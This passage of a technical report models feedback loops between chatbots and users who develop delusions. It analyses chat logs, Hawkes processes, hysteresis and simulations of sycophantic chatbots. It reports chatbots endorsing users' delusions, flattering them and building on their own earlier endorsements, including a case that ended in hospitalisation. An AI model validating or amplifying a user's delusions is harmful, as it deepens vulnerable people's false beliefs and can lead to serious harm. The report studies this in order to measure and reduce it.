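With some logs, no method can recover b. *System Identification, Lecture 8* (Pelckmans, 2010) gives an example that can be adapted to chatbots. Suppose the user's next conviction is a times her last one, plus b times the chatbot's last validation, plus noise, and the chatbot's validation is always exactly 0.8 times her conviction. Her next conviction is then (a + 0.8b) times her last one, plus noise. If that combined coefficient is estimated from the log as 0.74, a could be 0.5 and b 0.3, or a could be 0.74 and b zero, in which case there is no loop and her conviction persists without the chatbot's influence.

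Pelckmans shows that either an outside signal or switching the feedback between two settings solves this. A model update can make this switch. If the new chatbot mirrors at 0.4 instead of 0.8, and the persistence falls from 0.74 to 0.62, then 0.4b = 0.12 and b = 0.3. This assumes that the update changed only the mirroring and that similar people kept using the product.

Even when the data can identify b, a large log may contain little information about it. *Asymptotic Variance Expressions for Closed-Loop Identification* (Gevers, Ljung and Van den Hof, 2000) shows that only input variation from outside the loop makes the estimate more precise. By the paper's formula, if a tenth of the variation in the chatbot's validation is external, the estimate has ten times the variance of one from an open-loop experiment with the same total variation.

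Researchers on recommender systems face the same difficulty with ratings, since a high rating may reflect a person's taste or the system's suggestion. Sinha, Gleich and Ramani (2017), in *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, call separating the two "impossible without strong modeling assumptions". They assume, among other things, that the spectral radius of the feedback is below 1. This makes their equations solvable, but making the same assumption for chatbots would rule out a self-sustaining loop before looking at the data.

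### The chat logs of 19 people

Mehta and colleagues applied a version of the direct approach to the logs of 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. Most of the logs came through a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them. Ten of the 19 mainly used GPT‑4o, one used GPT‑5, and the model was unknown for the other eight. The logs contain 390,447 messages.

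A language model labelled 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' messages as endorsing a delusion, meaning an impossible or highly implausible idea that the writer appeared to believe.

The statistical model works with log-odds. If p is the probability that a message endorses a delusion, its log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)), and adding 1 to them multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Write H for the human and C for the chatbot, with the source of an influence before its target. Then:

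log-odds of a user endorsement = α_H + β_CH z_CH + β_HH z_HH

log-odds of a chatbot endorsement = α_C + β_HC z_HC + β_CC z_CC

Each α is a baseline, each β is the strength of a path, and each z is a running total of past endorsements that fades over time:

z(t) = e^(−λ) (z(t−1) + number of new endorsements)

One step of t is one turn of the speaker whose message the model is predicting. A larger λ means faster fading, and the half-life is ln 2/λ turns. All the totals return to zero when a new conversation starts, and each person has their own baselines and strengths. The averages were:

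| Path | Strength β | Half-life in turns | Average influence in the logs, in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User to self | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to self | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

One user endorsement of a delusion raised the chance that the chatbot's next message would endorse one from a baseline of about 7% to 21%, but little of this effect remained two turns later. One chatbot endorsement raised the chance for the user's next message from a baseline of about 5% to 8%. Because the chatbots' effect faded more slowly and they endorsed delusions more often, on average they influenced users more than users influenced them.

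The chatbot's influence on itself was by far the largest. It lasts, so the effects of successive endorsements accumulate, even though it isn't unusually strong at any one moment. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel, which keeps turning after the push that started it. This self-influence multiplied the odds of an endorsement by at least 7.4 in about a quarter of chatbot messages, while users' self-influence did so in only 2.8% of user messages.

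Refitting the model without the chatbot-to-user path tested whether the chatbots influenced the users at all. The full model's log-likelihood, a measure of how well it predicts the labels, was higher by 1,494. Doubling this gives a test statistic of 2,988 with three degrees of freedom, where anything above about 8 is significant at the 5% level. So the chatbots' messages almost certainly help to predict the users' later ones. But with so many messages, even a small improvement is significant, and the log-likelihood improved by only about 1%.

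### A rough gain from the published averages

Mehta and colleagues don't report a loop gain, so all the gains below are approximations calculated from their averages.

One endorsement adds β e^(−λ) to the target's log-odds on its next turn, β e^(−2λ) on the turn after, and so on. The series adds up to β/(e^λ − 1). When the log-odds rise by a small amount, the probability p rises by p(1 − p) times that amount. If each side sends one message per turn, one extra endorsement therefore leads directly to this many extra endorsements by the target:

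p(1 − p) β/(e^λ − 1)

For the user-to-chatbot path, the series adds up to 5.68/(e^1.51 − 1) = 1.61. At the chatbots' observed rate of 28.6%, p(1 − p) is 0.204, so the entry is 0.33. The other three follow in the same way:

| | From one user endorsement | From one chatbot endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Extra endorsements by the user | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| Extra endorsements by the chatbot | 0.33 | 0.82 |

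The largest eigenvalue of this matrix is about 0.90. It serves as the loop gain, but is measured per generation of messages instead of per trip round the loop. An endorsement leads to others, which lead to more, and each generation is eventually about 90% as large as the last.

Deleting a path shows how much it contributes to the eigenvalue. Without the chatbot-to-user path, the eigenvalue falls only to 0.82, because the chatbot's self-influence alone is enough to keep it there. Deleting the self-influence instead lowers it to 0.47. On these figures, stopping chatbots from building on their own earlier endorsements would weaken the process far more than stopping those endorsements from influencing users.

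The fall from 0.90 to 0.82 matters because both values are close to 1. If self-influence were the only path, one chatbot endorsement would lead to fewer than six in total, counting itself. With the user in the loop, it leads to about nine by the chatbot and 1.7 by the user.

The result depends heavily on the endorsement rates, because p(1 − p) is largest when p is 50% and small when p is near zero. At the baseline rates, where users endorse a delusion in about 5% of their messages and chatbots in about 7%, the largest eigenvalue is 0.29. If both rates were 50%, it would be 1.21. So with the same β and λ, the loop dies out in a calm conversation and grows in an escalated one.

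The estimate of 0.90 is too imprecise to show whether the eigenvalue is above or below 1. Varying only the chatbot's self-influence across its 95% confidence interval, from 1.05 to 1.44, moves the eigenvalue from 0.79 to 1.01. The estimate also averages over very different people and conversations. If the chatbot endorsed delusions at a rate of 7% in half of its messages and 50% in the other half, the average would be about the observed 28.6%, but the average of p(1 − p) would be 0.158 instead of 0.204. The chatbot's two entries would then be almost 30% too high. Other differences could make the estimate too low, for example if the most easily influenced people also had the highest rates. All 19 people had come to harm, so the estimate is weak evidence about ordinary users.

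The labels are another weakness. Judged by the majority view of three human raters, a third of the user messages labelled as endorsements weren't endorsements, and a fifth of the real endorsements weren't labelled. The raters agreed with each other only moderately. Mehta and colleagues treat the labels as exact, so their confidence intervals don't include this error.

### Would the users have spiralled anyway?

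The predictive link that Mehta and colleagues found is an example of *Granger causality*. One series Granger-causes a second if its past improves predictions of the second beyond those made from the second's own past alone. Mehta and colleagues note that this is necessary for causal influence but doesn't prove it, since something missing from the log could affect both speakers.

Mehta and colleagues cite *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) for the rival view that the users would have become deluded anyway, although the report doesn't endorse that view. It describes a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe that she could talk to her dead brother through GPT‑4o. She was taking prescription stimulants and had gone 36 hours without sleep. The chatbot first warned her that it couldn't replace her brother, but later told her she was "at the edge of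 something", and within hours she was in hospital.

Antipsychotic medication cleared the woman's delusions. They returned three months later, after she had stopped taking it, restarted the stimulants and again slept badly. By then she was using GPT‑5, which she found harder to manipulate, and the delusions arose largely without its encouragement. Pierre and colleagues write that this second episode supports the possibility that the chatbot's role is "more coincidental than causal". But they concluded from the logs before her first admission that the chatbot had clearly helped the delusions to form. In Live Science's article *Diagnostic dilemma*, Amandeep Jutla, a neuropsychiatrist who wasn't involved in the case, said the chatbot was unlikely to be the only cause.

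Granger causality has trouble ruling out a cause such as sleep deprivation. Suppose the chatbot has no effect on the user, and 80% of her underlying conviction carries over from one turn to the next. A grader scores each of her messages with a random error as large as the real variation between messages. The chatbot reads the whole message, and its validation is 0.8 times her underlying conviction plus random variation of the same size. If an analyst predicts the user's next score from her last score and the chatbot's last reply, the reply gets a coefficient of 0.24. The reply improves the prediction only because it is a second measurement of her underlying conviction. With enough messages, the coefficient would be highly significant even though the true path gain is zero.

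The chatbot-to-user path in the 19 logs may still be real, since experiments in which researchers controlled the chatbot's behaviour have found effects on people's confidence and attachment. But those experiments used puzzles and everyday conversation, and the logs alone can't show how large the effect is in someone who is losing touch with reality.

The dispute matters less for the chatbot's self-influence, because researchers can measure it without human participants by editing the chatbot's earlier replies in a prefilled conversation. Self-influence accounts for most of the 0.90, so this inexpensive experiment would check the largest part of the estimate.

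### Events that trigger other events

Some logs contain only the times at which something happened, such as when a monitor flagged a message. Statisticians often analyse such data with a *Hawkes process*, a model in which each event temporarily makes further events more likely. The rate of events at time t is:

rate(t) = μ + n × (sum of h(t − tᵢ) over past events)

Here μ is the background rate, tᵢ is the time of an earlier event, and h describes how that event's influence fades. The area under h is 1, so n, called the *branching ratio*, is the average number of events that each event directly triggers. It corresponds to the loop gain. If μ and n are constant and n is below 1, the average rate settles at μ/(1 − n), just as the level in the simple model settles at u/(1 − g).

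Statisticians call events that come from the background "immigrants", and the other events are their descendants. The log doesn't show which messages are immigrants, but the model can be used to calculate the probability of each possible origin. Suppose that when a message arrives, the background contributes 0.2 to the rate, one earlier message 0.5 and another 0.3. The new message then has a 20% chance of being an immigrant, a 50% chance of being the first message's offspring and a 30% chance of being the second's. For each message, adding up the probabilities that later messages are its offspring gives its expected number of offspring, and the average across messages is a new estimate of n. The analyst recalculates the probabilities with that estimate and repeats until the numbers stop changing.

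With several speakers, a matrix of influences replaces n, and the process is stable if the matrix's spectral radius is below 1. Ross and Deutsch (2026), in *The Ancestor Hawkes Process with an Application to Group Chat Data*, fitted such a model to a nine-person group chat using only the sender and time of each message. They argue that the ordinary version misses an important distinction between messages that start an exchange and replies. If Anna asks who wants to go to a restaurant, her friends are likely to answer, but they are less likely to answer if she writes "I would love to come!" in reply to someone else's invitation. Ross and Deutsch therefore use a separate matrix for each kind of message. Whether a chain of messages dies out depends only on the matrix for replies, because every message after the first is a reply.

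In delusional conversations, a chatbot may also respond very differently to a user who arrives with a strange idea than to one who repeats the chatbot's own phrase back to it. The gain depends on what happens after the idea has entered the loop, but an analyst who fitted a single matrix would mix the two kinds of response.

### Estimating the gain from the share of imported cases

Epidemiologists use a simple version of this method for measles. *Factors Associated With Measles Transmission in the United States* defines the effective reproduction number R as the average number of people infected by each case in a partly immune population. An outbreak can sustain itself only if R is above 1. Suppose a country has 100 cases, and 21 of those people caught measles abroad while 79 caught it from another case within the country. The 100 cases caused 79 infections, so R is 0.79. In general, R is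 1 minus the share of cases caught abroad.

*Monitoring progress towards the elimination of measles in Iran* estimated R from outbreaks between 2014 and 2016. The estimate was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.86) from the share of imported cases, 0.83 from the sizes of the outbreaks, and 0.76 from the number of generations in each. The agreement between the methods is reassuring, although all three used data from the same outbreaks.

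This method can show whether a fix weakened the loop or only reduced its symptoms. In the earlier comparison of fixes, two of every ten bad replies originally came from outside, and the loop generated the other eight. Halving the drive leaves one from outside and four from the loop, so the loop's share is still 80%. Cutting the gain to 0.6 leaves two from outside and three from the loop, so the loop's share falls to 60%. The share therefore distinguishes the two fixes, even though both leave five bad replies. The developer has to wait for the level to settle before measuring the share, because just after the drive falls, the log still contains bad replies descended from the earlier, larger inflow.

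Sorting the cases is much harder in conversations. Doctors can ask where a measles patient has travelled, but 29 of the 153 Iranian outbreaks still had no known source. Allan Brooks's first remark about physics seems to have been his own idea, but many of his later ideas combined his thoughts with ChatGPT's. If half of the imported cases in the example above were misclassified as homegrown, the estimated gain would be 0.9 instead of 0.8.

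The share of triggered events also can't exceed 1, so this method can't give a gain above 1. Sornette (2026), in *Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes*, simulated a process whose branching ratio was 0.65 except during a short episode, when it rose to 1.35. Triggered events made up 92% of the total in a typical run, so an analyst using this method would have estimated a gain of 0.92 and missed the episode.

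### Shared causes and drifting base rates

A Hawkes process with a constant background attributes every cluster of events to triggering. But events also cluster when the background rate changes, and then the estimated branching ratio is too high.

Filimonov and Sornette (2013), in *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model*, measured the size of this error. They generated artificial events at the daily rates of price changes in real market data, but with no triggering, so the true branching ratio was zero. The fitted ratio stayed close to 1 for most of the 14 years they covered. In another simulation, they joined two records that both had a branching ratio of 0.5 but whose background rates differed by 40%, and the estimate was 0.9. The usual check of model fit, which looks for leftover patterns in the timing of events, didn't detect the problem.

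They were disputing other researchers' conclusion that financial markets constantly operate near a branching ratio of 1. The same problem affects research on online conversation. *Social feedback amplifies emotional language in online video live chats* (2024) warns that assuming a constant baseline pushes the estimate towards 1. In chatbot logs, the baseline can drift for many reasons, including late nights, news stories, model updates and episodes of mania.

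The problem may also affect the estimate from the 19 users. Mehta and colleagues' model gives each person a single baseline for all their conversations, but the same person may ask about recipes in one conversation and theories of the universe in another. Suppose a chatbot endorses delusions in 5% of its messages in half of the conversations and 50% in the other half, and no message influences any other. In the combined log, the chatbot's next message is an endorsement 46% of the time after an endorsement and 21% of the time after any other message. With a single baseline, this difference of 25 percentage points would look like self-influence. Some of the chatbots' apparent self-influence may therefore come from differences between topics. Giving each conversation its own baseline would reduce this error, but wouldn't remove the error caused by changes within a conversation.

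Timing can help separate a changing background from triggering, because background events occur regardless of earlier events, whereas triggered events follow the events that caused them after a typical delay. Sornette had a program decide whether simulated data contained a temporary rise in the branching ratio, in the background, in both or in neither. When the background alone had risen fivefold, the program wrongly reported a branching ratio above 1 in 0.5% of simulations. When the branching ratio really had risen above 1, the program detected it in 71%. These results assume that the analyst knows how long one event's influence lasts. In a version that considered only changes in the branching ratio, assuming an influence twice as long as the real one raised the false alarm rate from 4% to 34%.

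Sornette then applied the method to the 2015 outbreak of MERS, a viral respiratory disease, in South Korea. Assuming a constant branching ratio gave an estimate of 1.77, which suggests the outbreak was out of control throughout. When the ratio was allowed to change over time, the estimates were about 27 infections from the traveller who brought the virus, about 3.9 from each person who fell ill between 17 and 27 May, and about 0.05 from each person who fell ill from 28 May. The level, measured here by daily cases, kept rising until 1 June, after the gain had fallen sharply.

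Two outside sources of information made this estimate credible. Earlier research had established that about 12.6 days pass between one person's symptoms and those of the people they infect, and contact tracers had independently attributed 26 cases to the traveller. For chatbots, researchers could use scripted conversations to measure how long a reply's influence lasts, and recorded random variation in replies to estimate how much of what follows is due to the reply.

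Even then, detecting a branching ratio slightly above 1 takes a lot of data. By Sornette's formula, a 50% chance of detecting a ratio of 1.05 requires about 2,000 events during the episode itself. The 19 users received an average of about 3,100 endorsing messages each over their entire logs, so one person's record might barely be enough.

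## What if the gain changes as a conversation escalates?

The gains calculated from the 19 users' chat logs ranged from 0.29 to 1.21, depending on how often the user and the AI endorsed delusions. A gain measured in a calm conversation may therefore be a poor estimate of the gain in an escalated one.

### Gain as the slope of a curve

Suppose a researcher plots the level after a trip round the loop against the level before it. In the linear model the plot is a straight line, so its slope, g, is the same at every level. A real response has to flatten at both ends, as an S-shaped curve does, because nobody can be less than unconvinced or more than certain. The curve's slope at the current level is the *local gain*, the share of a very small disturbance that comes back when the loop is at that level.

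Here is an invented loop, with the level x running from 0 to 100 and a drive u that shifts the curve sideways:

x(t+1) = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.08(x(t) + u − 70)))

If y is the level after the trip, the local gain is 0.08 × y(100 − y)/100. It peaks at 2 when y is 50 and approaches zero as y nears 0 or 100. In *Phase Transitions in Affective Meaning Divergence*, Litchiowong (2026) derives the same kind of slope for a mathematical model of whether two people keep repairing their misunderstandings.

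With a drive of 25, three levels reproduce themselves from one trip to the next:

| Level | Local gain | A small disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 0.27 | fades |
| 39.9 | 1.9 | grows |
| 98.7 | 0.11 | fades |

The loop can rest at 3.5 or at 98.7. The level of 39.9 is a threshold between them, and a conversation on either side of it moves away from it. The next table follows three conversations that start at the calm resting state and receive pulses of different sizes:

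| Trips after the pulse | Pulse of 10 | Pulse of 30 | Pulse of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.5 | 33.5 | 43.5 |
| 1 | 7.4 | 28.5 | 47.0 |
| 2 | 4.7 | 21.1 | 54.0 |
| 3 | 3.8 | 12.9 | 67.3 |
| 4 | 3.6 | 7.1 | 85.6 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 4.6 | 96.3 |

Dividing the excess after one trip by the size of the pulse would give a gain of about 0.4 for the small pulse, 0.83 for the medium one and 1.09 for the large one, even though the loop didn't change between tests. The estimates differ because a small pulse measures the slope at the resting state, while a large one averages the slope over all the levels it crosses.

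The gain of 0.11 at the top means that corrections fade quickly, so a low gain is not good news here, although it is in the linear model. If a friend's objection lowers the level from 98.7 by 50 points, the conversation climbs back to 98.7. An objection that lowers it by 60 points takes it below the threshold, and the conversation then calms down without further help. The corrections in Luthra's simulations, which wore off within a few turns, may have been too small to reach such a threshold.

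### Undoing the cause may not undo the state

Suppose the drive rises from zero to 35 and then falls back, slowly enough for the level to settle at each value.

| Drive | Level on the way up | Level on the way down |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 93.7 |
| 20 | 2.1 | 97.9 |
| 30 | 6.3 | 99.1 |
| 35 | 99.4 | 99.4 |

When the drive passes 33.3, the calm state disappears and the level jumps. Lowering the drive to 30 doesn't bring the level back down, because the escalated state survives until the drive falls below 6.7. This dependence on the past is called *hysteresis*. A developer who halved the drive from 34 to 17 would protect new users, but users who had already escalated would stay escalated.

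Reducing the loop's steepness narrows this gap. On the scale used here, Litchiowong's thresholds are 36 points of drive apart when the steepest local gain is 2.5, 27 when it is 2, and 14 when it is 1.5. Litchiowong proves that if the gain never exceeds 1, there is only one resting state, so when the drive falls, the level comes down along the same path it went up.

When the two speakers respond differently, the local gain is the product of the slopes of their curves. Suppose a chatbot's path gain peaks at 0.75 and a user's at 1.5. The product can then reach 1.125, even though the chatbot always passes on less than it receives. An unstable state is therefore possible, but only if both curves are steep at the same operating point.

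Hysteresis also occurs among real language models. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, showed one AI agent at a time the opinions of all the others in its group and asked it to choose between two positions. They repeated this for nine models and 100 pairs of opinions. If m is the balance of opinion in the group, from −1 to 1, the average choice closely followed an S-shaped curve:

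average choice = tanh[β(m + h)]

Here h is the model's own bias, and β, its tendency to follow the majority, is also the steepest slope. There are two resting states only when β is above 1 and the bias isn't too strong. For Gemma 3 27B, more than 60% of the pairs met both conditions.

De Marzo and colleagues then added agents that never changed their minds. With 50 ordinary Gemma agents choosing between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", 35 stubborn agents flipped the majority, and it stayed flipped after they left. When the choice was between renewable and non-renewable energy, the group returned to its original view after the stubborn agents left, even when there had been 225 of them. The ordinary agents had no memory of earlier rounds, so the past could affect them only through the opinions currently displayed. In a conversation with a chatbot, the transcript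 could similarly carry the influence of earlier turns forward, although the experiment involved no people and each agent saw only a tally of positions.

### Thresholds in simulated users

The settings in Chandra and colleagues' simulation imply a threshold, though they did not set out to measure one. Their simulated user starts 50% sure of a falsehood and assumes the chatbot is impartial, so each reply multiplies her odds on the claim it favours by 1.5. With probability π, the chatbot supports whichever opinion she has just expressed. Otherwise it reports a random fact, which favours the truth 60% of the time.

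Let p be her belief in the falsehood. A sycophantic reply backs the falsehood with probability p and the truth with probability 1 − p, for a net push of 2p − 1. An impartial reply gives a net push of 0.2 towards the truth. The average push towards the falsehood is therefore:

π(2p − 1) − 0.2(1 − π)

This is zero at p = 52.5% when π is 0.8, at 60% when π is 0.5, and at 90% when π is 0.2. Above these thresholds, the average reply makes her more convinced. The paper doesn't report the thresholds, but they follow from its published settings. At π = 0.8, a single unlucky reply takes her from 50% to 60%, which is past the threshold. That fits the ten sample conversations the paper plots at this setting, in which some users quickly became sure of the truth and others of the falsehood.

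When π is below about 0.17, there is no threshold, because the average reply favours the truth whatever the user believes. But spirals were significantly more common at π = 0.1 than with an impartial chatbot. A chance run of misleading replies can move the user far from the truth even when the average reply favours it.

The user's half of the loop can also change during the conversation. When Chandra and colleagues gave the user an accurate understanding of how a sycophantic chatbot behaves, spirals became rarer once π reached 0.6, because the user noticed the flattery and discounted it. A developer who cut π from 0.8 to 0.5 could therefore see more spirals among such users. Restricting the chatbot to true statements reduced spirals but didn't stop them, since it could still choose which truths to mention. These results assume an ideal reasoner with two possible beliefs and no other source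 of information.

In Ghosh and colleagues' model, the flattery loop pushes conviction away from neutral while the user's own scepticism pulls it back. Let H be the log-odds of the delusional view. If the user has no prior leaning either way, then:

dH/dt = aH − 2r sinh H

The feedback a is the product of the echo and flattery gains, and r sets the strength of the scepticism. The function sinh H is close to H when H is small but grows exponentially when H is large, so scepticism eventually matches the feedback. The user returns to neutral if a is below 2r. Above 2r, neutral becomes the threshold between two resting states, which are at about 10% and 90% belief in the delusion when r = 0.5 and a = 2.

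The model represents outside evidence as a steady push against the delusion. Its equation implies that, with those values, the push must exceed 0.90 to move a user out of the delusional state. If a falls to 1.5, a push of 0.33 is enough. Hysteresis now helps, because a user who has crossed over stays there after the evidence stops. But if the chatbot picks sources that suit the user's existing view, the evidence adds to the feedback. The model assumes the chatbot's response is linear, so all the nonlinearity comes from assumptions about the user.

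Biswas (2026), in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, simulated 400 people who repeatedly solved a task alone, accepted an AI's answer unchecked or verified it. Seeing others accept answers unchecked made each person likelier to do the same. With a poor AI and hard tasks, only 4% of choices were to verify. Biswas then tried three remedies, and measured how much people lost compared with the best available choices:

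| | Share who verified | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 4% | 0.22 |
| Verifying made visible to others | 100% | 0.07 |
| Influence of unchecked use cut by 40% | 17% | 0.20 |
| Cost of verifying cut by 75% | 12% | 0.24 |

Making checking easier barely helped because it left the social pull in place. Making verification visible created a second reinforcing loop in the opposite direction, but this loop took over completely only above a threshold strength. At weaker settings, the recovery was partial. The comparison isn't quite even, since Biswas gave visible verification a weight of 1.0 and visible unchecked use only 0.3.

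The same paper gives a reason not to infer hysteresis from an equation. A simplified version, in which everyone is identical, has two resting states when the product of two parameters exceeds 4 and the advantage of being careful lies within a certain range. In the full simulation that product reached 6, but populations ended up in the same place whether they started with low or high trust in the AI, at every strength of social influence. This was still true when Biswas tripled the product. People differed and their circumstances kept changing, which smoothed the jump into a gradual slope. Averages over many chatbot users could be smooth for the same reason, even if individual users have sharp thresholds.

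### What model-to-model conversations settle into

In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had seven language models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. They converted each reply into 384 numbers that represent its content and style. When two copies of one model talked, the conversation moved from a shared opening towards a region typical of that model, and repeated runs reached similar regions. When different models talked, their final replies were on average 23.6% closer together than when each had talked to its own copy. Claude Haiku moved 27% of the way towards its partners' usual endpoints, while GPT-4.1 nano moved 67%.

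The models did not consistently become more extreme. Some softened their positions in both the supporting and the opposing role, GPT sometimes drifted towards the side it was supposed to oppose, and Grok held a strong position throughout. So a conversation can settle into a recognisable style without escalating. Ko and Geiping use "attractor" for the regions where conversations end up. However, they did not disturb settled conversations or start the same pair at different degrees of escalation, so their results don't show whether any pair has two resting states with a threshold between them.

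*Drift No More?* (2025) comes closer to measuring local gain. It fits a line that uses a model's current divergence from a reference to predict how much that divergence will change on the next turn. A slope of −0.6 means that 40% of a deviation remains after one turn. The correlations between divergence and its next change were below −0.7, which the paper takes as evidence of a force that restores equilibrium. But scores drawn independently at random on every turn would also give a correlation of about −0.7, because an unusually high score is normally followed by a lower one. Either the models returned to normal almost at once or the scores were noisy. In both cases, the line describes only the range of divergence that occurred in the conversations.

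### Testing from more than one starting point

A test that applies only small pulses to calm conversations can't detect a threshold. In the invented loop, it would measure a gain of 0.27 and miss that a 40-point pulse leads to near-certainty.

The researcher can instead prefill conversations at several levels, such as 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and measure the level after one trip around the loop. If it falls from 30 but rises from 50, a threshold lies between them. This method takes few turns, but it assumes that the level captures everything relevant about the conversation. A conversation in which the chatbot has flattered the user for weeks may develop differently from a short one at the same level, so the researcher should also let some conversations run until they settle. The researcher can then apply pulses of several sizes, in both directions, to find how far the level can be pushed from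 each resting state before it no longer returns.

Near a threshold, conversations that start identically can end in opposite states by chance. When 70% of De Marzo and colleagues' agents started with the opinion that the model normally disfavoured, some groups ended up almost unanimously for it and others almost unanimously against it. Averaging these outcomes would have wrongly suggested that the groups stayed divided. It is therefore more useful to report the share of runs that return to the calm state from each starting point.

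This share is also a better measure of a fix. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026), which models people losing skills as they rely on AI, counts an intervention as effective if it moves the boundary so that more starting points lead back to the good state. In the invented loop, lowering the drive from 25 to 15 raises the threshold from 40 to 60. A 40-point pulse that used to push the conversation past the threshold now dies out, even though the curve's maximum steepness is unchanged.

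To find hysteresis, the researcher has to raise the drive in steps and then lower it through the same steps without resetting the conversation. Starting a new conversation at each drive would reproduce only the upward half of the sweep, because every conversation would begin calm. Just past a threshold, the level changes slowly before it jumps, so a fast sweep detects both the upward and downward jumps too late. Even a loop with one resting state then appears to have a gap between the two halves. Repeating the sweep at half the speed shrinks a gap caused by sweeping too fast but leaves most of a real one. Simulated users are the only safe choice for the upward half, because it deliberately pushes a conversation into a state that may not reverse.

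### Slower recovery near a threshold

A calm state often weakens before it disappears, and small disturbances then take longer to fade. This is called *critical slowing down*. In the invented loop, the calm state's local gain is 0.17 at a drive of 20, and a small disturbance shrinks to a tenth of its size in 1.3 trips. At a drive of 30, the gain is 0.48 and this takes 3.1 trips. At 33, just short of the jump at 33.3, the gain is 0.82 and it takes 11.4 trips. The level is still only 11.5 at a drive of 33, so a count of symptoms would look fairly reassuring.

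If random disturbances keep arriving, slow recovery makes each reading more like the one before it (rising autocorrelation) and makes the readings vary more overall. In principle, a researcher could therefore detect the approaching threshold without imposing any disturbance.

Veraart, Faassen and colleagues (2012), in *Recovery rates reflect distance to a tipping point in a living system*, tested the idea on cyanobacteria, which are photosynthetic microbes. Too much light harms them, and beyond a critical level the population collapses. As the light approached that level, the population recovered more slowly from small disturbances and autocorrelation rose, but random variation made it impossible to predict when the collapse would come. A later experiment, *Hysteresis in an experimental phytoplankton population* (2015), found that recovery lagged when conditions improved. The cyanobacteria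 also adapted to strong light and departed from the path theory predicted. Chatbot users might do the same if they learned to distrust praise.

The method has done much worse with people. Helmich, Schreuder and colleagues (2024), in *Slow down and be critical before using early warning signals in psychopathology*, reviewed studies that asked participants about their moods for weeks or months and looked for rising autocorrelation or variance before symptoms changed. Signals came before only 36% of transitions to worse mental health in one study of young people, and before fewer than half of relapses and recoveries in depression. They also appeared in about a quarter of people who had no transition. The method has also done poorly in ecology, where a meta-analysis of 126 ecosystems found warnings before only 13% of transitions.

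An early warning signal can fail to appear for several reasons. A bereavement can push someone across a threshold while the calm state is as stable as before, and stopping a treatment suddenly can remove that state too quickly for slowing to appear. A person may also change gradually without losing stability, or lose stability in a mood that nobody is recording. In the simulations in *Anticipating Critical Transitions in Psychological Systems Using Early Warning Signals* (2023), the signals depended heavily on the details of the system and were very sensitive to noise. Cui, Olthof and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the research methods of early warning signals in clinical psychology*, suggest that some of the failures may come from methods that don't match the theory. If so, better studies are possible, but that isn't evidence that the signals work.

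Conversations have given weak results so far. Litchiowong compared 389 Wikipedia discussions that ended in a personal attack with 263 that stayed civil. Several indicators differed between the groups in the last five turns, but only by 0.20 to 0.36 standard deviations. The variance measures fell before the attacks, and faster than in civil discussions, whereas the theory predicts a rise. Litchiowong attributes this to variance having already peaked. From the first 60% of each discussion, the best set of features ranked a discussion that would derail above a civil one about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On Reddit, only one of four indicators was significant.

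A serious test with chatbots would need far longer records. By the usual approximation, distinguishing an autocorrelation of 0.3 from one of 0.5 requires about 170 turns in each of the two periods compared. The conversation would have to approach the threshold slowly enough for both periods to fit before the jump. Scoring errors as large as the real variation would halve the measured autocorrelation. Worsening sleep could raise it even if the loop did not change.

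The logs of the 19 users are long enough, at about 20,000 messages per person, but they include nobody who used a chatbot heavily and stayed well, so a researcher can't use them to count false alarms. Helmich and colleagues' *Detecting impending symptom transitions using early-warning signals* followed 41 people with depression, who reported their moods five times a day for four months, an average of 522 times each. Only nine had a sudden shift in symptoms. The more sensitive of the two methods used to track autocorrelation detected 44% of the shifts and gave false alarms for 27% of the other people, or about four correct warnings and nine false ones.

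Repeated small pulses should work better than waiting for natural fluctuations. With simulated users, a researcher could raise the drive in steps, measure recovery at each step, and check whether recovery slows before the conversation tips.

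## How can a broken loop be told from a damped or displaced one?

A low count of bad replies after an intervention can mean that the loop is broken, damped or displaced. The loop is *broken* if the researcher has shown that its gain is below a small bound set in advance. It is *damped* if something holds the behaviour down while disturbances still travel round the loop. A damped loop may have its old gain, like the breathing loop of the patients on CPAP, or a reduced gain that is still above the bound, as with acetazolamide. The loop is *displaced* if its reinforcement has moved to another behaviour, topic, path or product. If the measurements are too imprecise to show whether the gain is above or below the bound, the researcher cannot classify the loop yet.

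Engineers use "damping" in almost the opposite sense. To them, more damping means that disturbances fade faster, so a well-damped car stops bouncing soon after a bump. In this report, a damped loop can have a low level of bad behaviour and still take as long as ever to recover from a disturbance.

### What each outcome predicts

The table assumes a loop that had a gain of 0.8 before the fix, and a bound of 0.2 for calling it broken.

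| | Broken | Damped, gain unchanged | Damped, gain reduced | Displaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level of the targeted behaviour | Falls to little more than the drive | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Left of a 10-point pulse after one trip | Under 2 points | 8 points | 2 to 8 points | Little in the targeted behaviour, much in another |
| Speed of recovery | Nearly complete after one trip | As slow as before | Faster than before | Fast in the targeted behaviour, slow elsewhere |
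| Fix switched off, then on again | Regrows, then drops back in about a trip | Regrows, then drops back slowly | Regrows, then drops back somewhat faster | Regrows if the users or the behaviour return |
| Total, including other channels | Falls | Falls | Falls | Falls little or not at all |

The first row can't separate the outcomes. For the second, the researcher again has to measure the pulse as it arrives.

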